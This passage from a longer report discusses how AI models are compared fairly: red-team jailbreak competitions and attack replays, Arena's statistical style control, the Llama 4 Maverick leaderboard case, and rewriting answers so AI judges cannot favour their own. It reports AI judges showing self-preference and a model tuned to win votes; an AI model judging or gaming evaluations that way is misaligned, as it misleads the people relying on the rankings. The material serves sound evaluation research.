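The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received 19,600 attempts, many more than the most robust one. This reverses the 2025 pattern, but it needn't involve recognition either. Participants learn how robust a model is by attacking it, and may then keep attacking one that is easy to break.

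Targeting is unlikely to explain the whole range of success rates. In the earlier example, skilled attackers succeed five times as often as novices, so the rates for two equally robust models would differ by a factor of five even if only skilled attackers tried one and only novices tried the other. In the competition, the highest rate was 17 times the lowest. But targeting could easily explain some of the smaller gaps, such as the one between Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%). Under the same assumptions, this gap would appear if skilled attackers made 50% of the attempts on Sonnet and about 73% of those on Haiku.

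### What participants recognized

Nobody appears to have measured whether participants in these competitions could identify the models. Dziemian and colleagues report no such test, and the published results of the 2025 challenge don't include one. A couple of participants have given differing accounts of their experience.

*My First AI Red Team* (2026) is a newcomer's account of a Gray Swan event. The author was "fairly sure" from the models' writing that the same attack had worked on Claude, GPT and Gemini, but had no way to check. The author had designed the attack with one model in mind, so an attacker's ideas about a particular model can shape their technique. The author doesn't mention using these guesses to choose targets.

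Ayla Croft, who finished 31st in Gray Swan's 2024 championship, writes in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* that participants "had no clue which companies were behind which AI". She can't speak for every participant, and she later co-wrote Gray Swan's paper on the 2025 challenge. The 2024 championship had 25 models and allowed no follow-up messages, so participants saw less of each model's writing than they would have in a longer conversation.

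Attackers can also focus on certain models for reasons other than recognition. According to Croft, nobody broke Gray Swan's own three models in the first 24 hours, so the company extended the competition to a month, hoping someone would.

At the end of a competition, organizers could lift the ban, ask participants to guess the models' identities, and score the answers with a blinding index. They could then check whether participants had made more attempts on the models they identified correctly. Organizers will have opportunities to do this. CAISI plans to give feedback on the design of future competitions, and in its *Latest News*, Gray Swan announced a redesigned platform and a $300,000 challenge in October 2026.

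### Assigning the targets

Organizers can also assign attackers to models. In GSMA's challenge, groups of 20 to 30 people spend 25 minutes on one model and then move to the next, until everyone has attacked every model. Each model therefore gets the same attackers for the same length of time. People improve with practice, so the groups also need to attack the models in different orders.

Chatbot Arena's *RedTeam Arena* picks a model and a forbidden phrase at random and gives the player 60 seconds to make the model say the phrase. Thousands of people have played, according to Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*. A player who recognizes the model can't swap it for another but can still put in less effort.

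*IH-Challenge* (2026) shows that effort can vary even when organizers assign the targets. Each of 127 remote workers received ten combinations of a system and a type of task. They made an average of 33 attempts per task against GPT-5 Mini and 52 against a version trained to resist such attacks. The researchers interpret this as greater dedication, but if workers stopped once they succeeded, some of the increase would come from the trained version being harder to break. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the trained version, so the training seems to have helped despite the extra attempts. Giving everyone the same number of attempts would make the comparison fairer.

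### Replaying the same attacks

After a competition, organizers can run the same attacks on every model, so that attackers' choice of targets doesn't affect how many attacks each model faces. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust model, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding against it. The attacks succeeded most often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). They succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin.

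Uneven targeting may have made Gemini look worse in the competition. The mix of tasks is another possible reason. The replay used up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and task, so its mix differed from the competition's. Gemini was especially weak on tasks that involved operating a computer screen, where 16.2% of attacks had succeeded.

The replay set also depended on which models people had broken. It included 344 attacks that had worked on Gemini but only 44 that had worked on Opus. Attacks that beat a robust model tend to work on other models too. The 44 from Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A set with more attacks from robust models would therefore have produced higher success rates.

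*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used a more balanced design to test OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings for how much computation it used to answer. Forty people found a total of 20 successful prompts at each setting. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four settings, so they tested every setting with 80 prompts that had been developed against the others.

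A replayed attack can't adapt to a model's reply as a person would. Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks that had beaten a model often failed when repeated on the same model, and they recommend running each attack several times.

A replay also doesn't correct mistakes by the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge more often mistakes failures for successes on the first model and successes for failures on the second.

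### Adjusting for skill

If organizers know which attackers are skilled, they can calculate each group's success rate against each model separately, then weight the groups equally. In the earlier example, both models would then score 6%, the average of 10% and 2%.

In practice, organizers have to estimate skill from the results. Exam designers face a similar problem when students answer different questions, and they use a method called item response theory to estimate students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) applies it to people and models answering questions. For a red-team competition, the formula would become:

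P(attack succeeds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g × (attacker's skill − model's robustness)))

Here g controls how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between skill and robustness. When skill equals robustness, the chance is 50%. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, with the attacker and the AI model as opponents.

If g is 1 and both example models have a robustness of 0, the skilled attackers' 10% success rate corresponds to a skill of −2.2 and the novices' 2% rate to −3.9. The formula would then rate the two models as equally robust, whatever the mix of attackers. Against a model with a robustness of 1, it predicts success rates of 3.9% for skilled attackers and 0.7% for novices.

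The method needs enough people to attack several models each, because it can't otherwise separate a strong attacker from a weak target. It also assumes each attacker is equally skilled against every model. Someone who recognizes Claude and knows a technique that works on it will be more effective against Claude than against other models. If many attackers used such techniques, the method would rate Claude as less robust. Assigning targets wouldn't solve this, because people could still recognize the model they were given. Replaying their attacks on every model would at least show whether the technique worked only on Claude.

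## Adjusting rankings for style by statistics

A leaderboard can adjust for style by including it as a variable in the formula it fits to the votes. Arena calls this style control. It measures the length and formatting of both answers in every comparison, estimates how much these features affect votes, and ranks the models by their strength after removing that effect.

### From counts to a corrected rating

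Arena's original version counts four things in each answer: tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, it turns the two answers' counts into a relative difference. For length, this is:

length difference = (A's tokens − B's tokens) / (A's tokens + B's tokens)

If A writes 40 tokens and B writes 20, the difference is 20/60, or 0.33. If A writes 520 and B writes 500, it is 20/1,020, or 0.02. A is 20 tokens longer both times, but a reader would notice the extra length only in the first case. Arena then rescales the differences to compare the effects of different features.

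The rescaled differences go into the Bradley–Terry formula alongside the models' strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here β_A and β_B are the natural logarithms of the two models' strengths, z₁ to z₄ are the four style differences, and γ₁ to γ₄ are the style coefficients, which measure how strongly each difference affects the vote. If every γ were zero, this would be the plain rating formula. Logistic regression estimates β and γ together, and Arena ranks the models by β. One unit of β equals about 174 rating points.

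Suppose models A and B meet in 2,000 battles, and length is the only style feature. A writes the longer answer in 1,600 battles and the shorter one in 400, and the rescaled difference is always 1 or −1. A wins 60% of the battles in which its answer is longer and 50% of those in which it is shorter, or 58% overall. The plain formula would put A 56 points ahead. The formula with a length term has to fit both groups of battles:

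β_A − β_B + γ = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

β_A − β_B − γ = ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

Both β_A − β_B and γ therefore equal 0.20, and A's lead shrinks to 35 points. A should win 55% of the time when the two answers are the same length. The other 21 points came from A's longer answers.

The calculation works only because A sometimes wrote the shorter answer. If A's answers had always been longer by the same amount, these battles couldn't have separated the effect of length from A's strength. On a real leaderboard, all the models share the same style coefficients, so battles between other models also help estimate them. Because each model has its own strength in the formula, length doesn't look valuable just because the best models write long answers. The estimate comes mainly from battles in which a model writes more or less than it usually does against the same opponent.

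### What Arena found in 2024

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced the method there in August 2024. Its *Does style matter?* tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude ranked lower than many users expected. It estimated the coefficients with length and formatting together, then with each alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
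|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. If the features were scaled by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent would win 56% of battles between equally strong models, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win 51%. On the same assumption, one standard deviation of extra length adds about 43 rating points, compared with about 13 for the same increase in all three formatting features combined.

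The three formatting coefficients added up to 0.211 when the regression left out length, compared with 0.074 when it included length. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect of formatting was probably due to length.

The corrections changed some models' ranks substantially. Models share a rank in this table when the votes don't clearly separate them, so several were in sixth place before the corrections.

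| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting had a small effect on average but a large one on some models. Controlling for length moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, and controlling for formatting as well moved it up another four. A coefficient describes a typical difference between two answers, so a model that uses unusually little formatting can lose more than the average suggests. Many models also had similar ratings, so a change of a few points could move a model several places.

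The changes were larger for some models on prompts that Arena classed as hard. On those prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

### Tone and emoji

By April 2025, newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and style control didn't measure that. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* therefore added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

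Emoji had almost no effect once the other features were in the regression, with a coefficient of −0.004. Voters liked a very positive tone (0.029) and disliked a negative one (−0.043), but the coefficient for length (0.238) was more than five times as large as that for any tone. With these features added to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

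Without adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A simple preference for cheerfulness doesn't fit all the results, because very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and merely negative ones 65% of the time.

LMArena's examples suggest why. In the "very negative" example, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies, bluntly but correctly, that this never happened and the question is nonsense. In the "negative" example, the chatbot criticizes the wording of a riddle about Sally's brothers and sisters, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters when the answer is one. A voter would have good reason to reject that answer even if it were polite. Two examples can't show how common this is, but tone and accuracy clearly don't vary independently, so a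 correction for tone may remove some of the effect of accuracy.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta had customized the experimental Maverick to appeal to voters. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison quotes, said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on the site. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that put it in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

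The downloadable version ranked 32nd once Arena had tested it, The Decoder (2025) reported on April 12. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that it placed behind older competitors, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg* that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be "way at the top". He said the released model had no such tuning, so it was "further down". He also said that optimizing too much for this kind of benchmark had led Meta astray, because it hadn't produced the product people used most or liked best.

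The gap of 30 places can't be attributed to style alone, because the two versions were different models and the tuning may have changed what the answers said as well as how they looked. The Decoder also noted that the differences between models' scores were often marginal, so 30 places may represent a modest difference in rating. Still, Zuckerberg's account shows that a developer could raise a model's rank a great deal by training for what voters like.

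Style control could reduce this advantage only where the tuning changed a feature it measured, such as answer length or the number of headings. After LMArena added tone, it could also adjust for extra enthusiasm. It would not adjust for better jokes or a habit of calmly agreeing with the user.

Arena also requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can evaluate the model again. Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. These rules would have kept the customized Maverick's score off the leaderboard, but they still allow a developer to tune a model for voters and then release that same model.

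### Arena's version in late 2026

Style control is now a standard part of Arena's rankings. The Arena dataset of past and current leaderboards includes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and document questions. LMArena had said it would extend sentiment control to every category, but the dataset has no separate ranking for sentiment control.

In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web. It made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference, which implies that the style-controlled ranking was already the default elsewhere. Using a single coefficient for length means assuming that extra words have the same effect on every kind of question, which is a general weakness of the method. A long answer may annoy someone who asks for a country's capital but suit someone planning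 a trip there.

In May 2026, Arena began correcting in the same way for whether an answer appeared on the left and whether its model was related to the one used earlier in the chat. It added a term for each to the regression and estimated the size of each from the votes. LMArena has published the code for the style-controlled rankings and some of its voting data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation or test other features.

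### Two other versions

AlpacaEval is an automated test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. AI judges can also be biased toward long answers, and the test's length-controlled version adjusts for this with a similar regression. It measures length differently from Arena, using a formula that LMSYS gives for comparison:

length difference = tanh((A's length − B's length) / σ)

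Here σ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh levels off at 1 and −1. If σ is 400 tokens, an answer 20 tokens longer than its rival scores 0.05, whether the rival has 20 tokens or 500. Arena's formula gives those two cases very different scores. A difference of 1,200 tokens scores 0.995 and one of 2,400 scores almost exactly 1, so doubling a large difference barely changes the score.

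The length-controlled version corrects for an AI judge's preference for long answers but not for its preference for particular phrases. If the judge favors its own way of writing, correcting for length alone will leave most of that preference in the score.

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, ran a leaderboard on a chat application. Users talking to one model occasionally received two unlabeled answers, one from that model and one from a rival. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

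Scale AI's regression had one term each for the differences in tokens, all Markdown formatting combined, and loading time. It also adjusted for which answer came from the model already in use. The table shows how each control changed a model's rank in September 2025. As in Arena's study, models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
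|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without Markdown formatting, and controlling for formatting alone raised it from ninth to fifth. This is a good case for style control, because missing formatting is weak evidence of how well o3 answers questions. With all three controls, o3 was ninth again, because the other two controls lowered its rank.

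Loading time is harder to interpret. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. The slower model may in fact have reasoned more carefully. The thinking versions of Claude, which reason before they answer, beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though such prompts were rare. If the extra time sometimes improves the answer, correcting for loading time will remove part of a thinking model's real advantage.

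### When a longer answer is a better answer

The same objection applies to length and formatting. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer than one that gives only the result, and it may also be more accurate and useful. LMSYS uses this example to illustrate a limitation of its own study. A regression on past votes can't show whether people chose such an answer for its length or for its explanation.

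In the earlier example, A won 60% of battles when its answer was longer and 50% when it was shorter. The votes would look the same if voters didn't care about length at all and A's longer answers won because they contained better explanations. In that case, style control would still cut A's lead from 56 points to 35, which would be a mistake because the whole lead would reflect better answers.

Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality using about 98,000 battles from Arena. A program predicted the winner from only 11 style features, such as word count, bold text and flattery. Given one battle that a model had won and one it had lost, the program scored the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Flattery made no detectable difference.

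To check whether style was just a sign of a better model, Liu looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. The program's score fell to 58.5%, still above the 53% scored by a prediction based only on the two models' win rates. The coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraphs and bullet points became more important. Much of the apparent advantage of long answers had therefore come from battles between strong and weak models.

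Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched, but 58.5% is not far enough above guessing to support so strong a claim. Two models with the same win rate can also give answers of different quality to a particular question, and the better answer may be better organized. Liu's test rules out the idea that style predicts votes only because strong models share a style, but not the possibility that the better answer in each battle tends to have more paragraphs.

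A randomized experiment could separate the effects of style and substance better than statistical adjustment can. The organizer would prepare a long and a short version of an answer, with the same facts and reasoning, and choose at random which one each voter sees. Any difference in the votes would come from the presentation. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. It is hard to shorten an answer without removing anything a reader would value.

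Until then, it is reasonable for Arena to publish both rankings. The plain ranking reflects which answers people preferred as the models wrote them. The controlled ranking estimates which they would have preferred if the answers had been equally long and equally formatted. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may care more about the first, while someone who will feed the answers into another program has little use for attractive headings and may prefer the second. The dispute about length hardly matters for a model that does well in both. If a model drops 12 places in the controlled ranking, as Grok-2 mini did, readers know that its position depends on how they regard style.

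### Why style control can't remove identity bias

Publishing two rankings doesn't help with votes cast out of loyalty, because both rankings include them. In the earlier example, loyal voters gave model A a 21-point lead over an equally good rival. If A's answers are as long and as heavily formatted as the rival's, the style differences are all zero. The regression then attributes the extra wins to A's strength, so the whole 21-point lead remains after style control.

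If recognition adds an amount δ to model A's chances in every battle, the formula contains the sum β_A + δ, and no number of votes can separate the model's strength from voters' loyalty. The effect of length can be separated from strength because length varies between answers from the same model.

Style control may even penalize models that did not benefit from identity bias. For example, many voters might recognize ChatGPT by its bold text and vote for it because they like ChatGPT. Answers with more bold text would be easier to recognize and so would win more of these votes. The regression would attribute this to a general liking for bold text and lower the ratings of every model that uses it, including models with no loyal users, while ChatGPT would keep part of its undeserved advantage.

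To correct for recognition directly, a platform would need to know which voters had recognized a model. Arena could correct for models related to the one used earlier in a chat because it knows which company made each model, but it has no record of which models voters believe they are comparing. Even if it collected voters' guesses and added them to the regression, the new term would also capture any other reasons a model's regular users have for preferring it.

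Scale AI's leaderboard may correct only part of the problem. Its users chose which model to talk to, so when two unlabeled answers appeared, they could know that one came from that model, and they could compare both with the earlier conversation. The regression adjusted for the average advantage or disadvantage of being the model already in use. But if GPT-4.1's users were more loyal than Claude's, an average across all models would leave some of GPT-4.1's advantage in its rating. Scale AI reports no test of whether users could identify the model they had been using.

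The features Arena measures are also only a small part of what makes a model recognizable. Sun and colleagues' classifier, for instance, relied mostly on word choice. A platform could add common phrases to the regression, but that would only adjust for how much voters like those phrases on average. Voters would still see the phrases and could still recognize the model before voting.

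## Rewriting answers into a common style

Style normalization, unlike style control, changes the answers before anyone judges them. An organizer can do this lightly, by removing bold text and headings, or drastically, by reducing every answer to a list of claims. Heavier rewriting hides more of a model's signature but is more likely to change the answer's content.

### One answer at each level

Suppose someone asks whether they can reheat rice that stood on the counter overnight, and a model replies:

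No, it's safest to throw the rice out, though I know that's annoying. Rice can carry *Bacillus cereus*, whose spores survive cooking, and at room temperature the bacteria can make a toxin that reheating doesn't destroy. If you've already eaten some, it may be reassuring that most people feel better within a day, but it's best to see a doctor if you don't.

The table shows what an evaluator might read instead.

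| Level | What the evaluator reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting stripped | The same words in plain text | Emphasis on the verdict and on the point about reheating |
| Length and format set in the prompt | No. Rice left out overnight can contain a toxin that reheating doesn't destroy, so throw it away. | Advice for someone who has already eaten the rice |
| Paraphrased by another model | Discard the rice. Bacteria that survived cooking may have made a toxin that heat does not remove. Anyone who ate it and still feels ill after a day should see a doctor. | Sympathy, the name of the bacterium, and the reassurance that most people recover within a day |
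| List of claims | Rice left out overnight is unsafe. *B. cereus* spores survive cooking. The bacteria can make a toxin at room temperature. Reheating doesn't destroy it. Most people recover within a day. Those who don't should see a doctor. | Sympathy, emphasis, and the links between the claims |

Stripping the formatting does little harm here, though it would do more to a recipe or a table of prices. It makes the most sense when an AI is the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. Four of the five AI judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time.

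An instruction in the prompt can limit an answer's length as well as its formatting. No second model rewrites the answer, so none can introduce a mistake. But the instruction makes the model write a different answer, and in the rice example it left out the advice a worried person most needs. The organizer learns how well each model writes under the limit, which may differ from how well it writes without one. Such instructions also hid very little of a model's signature in Sun and colleagues' tests.

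Paraphrasing removes a model's usual phrases and punctuation habits, but the paraphrasing model can alter the facts. Madler had models reword their own blog posts and told them to keep every claim, fact and link. An AI judge found that only 90.3% of the first attempts kept them all. After Madler had the models redo the faulty ones, the figure rose to 98.2%. An arena that rewrote answers while visitors waited would have little time for such checks.

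A paraphrase can also change the tone. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after GPT-3.5 rewrote texts by people, programs that estimate an author's traits rated the writers as less empathetic, more concerned with morality and considerably older. A newer model might do better, but any rewriter that gives every answer the same voice will erase some differences that readers care about.

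Reducing an answer to a list of claims removes nearly all its wording and makes each fact easy to check. This works better for questions about food safety than for requests for a poem, which may contain no claims. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) went further, using prompts that rewrote two answers in the same sentences so that they differed only in their essence. A language model first answered the question without seeing either answer, and its reply supplied the shared style. In the rice example, the rewritten answers would differ in little beyond "no" and "yes".

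### How much of the signature survives

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers of five chatbots, then trained new classifiers on the results. The classifiers identified the original chatbot 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese, and 58.1% after each answer was summarized in one paragraph, compared with 20% for guessing. A summary can hardly preserve much of the original phrasing, so the chatbots' answers must also have differed in content.

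In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) found that paraphrasing made the source model much harder to identify. A detector that counted words and pairs of words could tell which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk 98.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the passages. After a rewrite in the style of company reports, it was 29.0%, about twice the accuracy of guessing.

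Differences in training data explain much of the disagreement. Armstrong's detector learned only from original passages, while Sun and colleagues' classifiers learned from rewritten ones. Armstrong also used rewritten examples to train another detector, which counted short sequences of characters.

| Kind of rewriting | Trained on originals only | Trained on all four kinds of rewriting | Trained on the other three kinds |
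|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Style of company reports | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Rewrite meant to avoid identification | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The detector's scores recovered almost completely, even when its training had not included the kind of rewriting it faced. These scores may overstate its ability, because the passages all covered one subject. Armstrong also paraphrased each passage with a model from a different family than the model that wrote it. If different authors therefore had different rewriters, the detector could have learned to recognize the rewriter instead of the author. An arena could remove that clue by using the same rewriter for every answer.

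If an arena rewrote every answer into a common style, regular voters would repeatedly see rewritten answers and then learn which model wrote the original. That would give them the kind of labeled examples that restored Armstrong's detector. People probably learn much less from such examples than a program does, but the blinding could still look better in a first-week test than it would a year later.

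Rewriting can also make one model look like another. Armstrong allowed a detector to give no answer when its confidence was low, yet after passages were rewritten in company-report style, it still named a single wrong model for 40.8% of them, and for 85.7% of those from one source model. Consistent mistakes can bias a ranking too, so an organizer should check which models people name after the rewriting, as well as how often people name the right one.

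Rewording has less effect on the structure of a text. In Madler's experiment, rewording removed 73% of the 13-word sequences in an average post, but a program that used only structure could still separate AI posts from human ones. Its score, which gives equal weight to human and AI posts, fell from 97.0 to 96.1 out of 100. It misclassified 18 of 1,450 reworded AI posts as human, up from 9 before rewording.

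Madler tested whether structure could identify the particular model only on the original posts, not the reworded ones, so the results don't show that each model's own signature survived rewording. Each model also reworded its own posts, whereas an arena's operators would want one rewriter for all the answers. The extent of the rewording varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaving 53.5% of the 13-word sequences in its posts intact and Gemini 3 Flash leaving 0.3%. A competing model asked to normalize the answers might change its own text less than its rivals', which is a good reason to choose a rewriter that isn't competing.

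### Telling AI from human ideas

In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector could recognize AI writing from its ideas after most of the original wording was removed. They turned each document into an outline, in which every item combined a role, such as "evaluation", with a short description of what the author had said. Another model then paraphrased the roughly 842,000 outlines used for training, so that the detector couldn't rely on leftover phrases.

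Across 19 tests, the detector flagged 91.1% of documents by AI and 0.6% of documents by people. On a further test set, shuffling the items or removing their roles made almost no difference, and using the roles alone was only slightly better than guessing, so it must have relied mainly on the descriptions of content. For example, a human camera review mentioned that a tripod blocks the battery hatch, while an AI review praised a speaker for "premium audio fidelity", which could apply to almost any speaker.

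IdeaLens distinguishes AI ideas from human ones but does not identify particular models, so it can't show that a Claude fan would recognize Claude from a list of claims. It is more directly relevant to comparisons that include a human professional, such as OpenAI's *GDPval*, because graders might still spot the AI's work after an organizer had standardized all the prose. The detector is also weaker on short texts, and its training documents had at least 500 words, far more than many chatbot answers.

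The researchers then varied how much of the plan a person had supplied. The detector flagged 94.9% of the documents an AI wrote from a bare topic, 6.8% of those it wrote from a full outline of a human document, and more than 96% of those it wrote from an outline of an AI document. In a smaller test, people wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI stories, and the detector flagged 68% of them.

A detailed prompt thus leaves a model fewer choices about content that could identify it. An organizer could make models harder to tell apart by asking them all to write from the same outline, but would then learn little about which model has the better ideas.

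### Disguising answers from AI judges

An AI judge can also be a competitor, so several researchers have tried to stop judges from recognizing their own answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about long passages and had them explain their choices. The researchers then looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and its rival's was right. A third model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

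This small change made the judges more accurate. Mistral Small correctly preferred the rival's answer 26.8% of the time before the change and 33.5% after. Kimi K2, GPT-OSS 20B and GLM-4.5 Air each gained about 3 percentage points. Thirty human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The change affected judges less when they assessed other models' work.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the gain to weaker self-recognition. But Mistral Small, which gained the most of these four models, initially recognized its own answers only 8.3% of the time, and that rate fell by just over one point. Kimi K2's recognition rate also fell by about one point, from 67.0% to 65.9%. Weaker recognition may explain part of the gain, but these figures don't suggest that it explains all of it.

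Across all the cases in which exactly one answer was right, the swaps improved accuracy for six of nine judges and reduced it for three. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop, 2.8%, although it was the judge that most needed help. It had picked itself as the winner over other models 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%. Altering only the judge's own answer is a useful experiment, but an organizer would have to alter both answers to treat the competitors fairly.

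The researchers next had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge. The judges became better at recognizing their own answers and favored their own mistakes more, although the researchers had expected self-preference to fall further. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the styles match, a judge favors the answer it agrees with. The human annotators had checked only the synonym swaps, so damage to the rival's answer during paraphrasing could also have contributed.

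Another test paired the rival's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge. The three strongest judges became more likely to accept that choice, even though they had originally chosen something else. Style therefore influenced them too. Equalizing it removes one source of bias but leaves the judge's mistaken beliefs in place.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both competitors' answers, which is closer to what an arena would do. It measured self-preference by comparing each judge's verdicts with those of unrelated AI judges. Rewriting in an "attractive" style reduced self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B not yet trained to chat, and a humorous style reduced it from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B.

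Rewriting can't correct a judge that is bad at the task. Roytburg and colleagues repeated Mahbub and Feng's reading test with their own control, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose their own wrong answers about a third of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers more often. Only Llama 4 Scout, the third judge, favored its own, by 6.5 points. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found something similar in the grading of students' mathematics. Researchers took 72 solutions that an AI judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format, but the judge was still badly wrong on 64 of them.

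### A dilemma for organizers

These results create a dilemma for anyone who wants to blind a comparison by rewriting the answers:

1. Users value some features of an answer's style.
2. Rewriting that hides the model removes those features.
3. The content that remains can still identify the model.

If the first two premises are true, people who judge rewritten answers are no longer judging what users would receive. If the third is also true, rewriting doesn't fully blind the comparison either.

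The first premise is hard to deny, because someone who has just eaten the rice may value the reassurance as much as the microbiology. It applies less to an AI judge's preference for Markdown, which the people in *Judging the Judges* barely shared.

The second premise is true of heavy rewriting but not of every edit. For example, a closing offer of storage tips may help a regular user recognize the model, and an organizer could delete it but keep the reassurance. A trained detector will still identify the model after such edits, but a human voter uses fewer clues. The organizer can ask people to guess the models before and after the edits, and stop editing when their guesses are no better than chance.

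The evidence for the third premise is that Sun and colleagues' classifiers could identify most chatbots from summaries, but nobody appears to have tested whether people can. Such identification is therefore a serious problem when a company wants to use software to recognize its own model, and perhaps when the judge is a language model. It may matter much less when the evaluators are ordinary visitors reading a list of claims.

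### Judging both versions

An organizer can collect votes on both the original and rewritten answers, showing each voter one version chosen at random. Suppose model A wins 55% of battles against model B with the original answers and 51% with the rewritten ones. Its lead shrinks from 35 rating points to 7. With about 2,450 votes on each version, the organizer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in win rates of this size.

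A may have lost the 28 points because voters like its style, because they recognize A and favor it, or because the rewriter damaged A's answers more than B's. The organizer can test for damage by having experts compare the claims in each original with those in the rewrite, and for identity bias by asking voters which model they think wrote each answer. If A loses just as much support among voters who can't recognize it, identity bias is unlikely to be the main reason.

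A method from *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) could show whether rewriting makes important facts harder to notice. That study concerns AI systems that decide how to settle complaints. The researchers made stronger and weaker versions of each complaint, rewrote them in standard styles, and calculated how much of the difference in the decisions remained:

retention = (strong score − weak score after rewriting) / (strong score − weak score before rewriting)

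An arena could do the same with correct answers and copies containing a planted mistake. If the correct version wins 80% of votes before rewriting and the faulty one wins 40%, the difference is 40 points. If rewriting changes those figures to 70% and 50%, the difference falls to 20 points and retention is 50%. Rewriting would then have hidden half the effect of a real error, which is a serious drawback even if it improves blinding.

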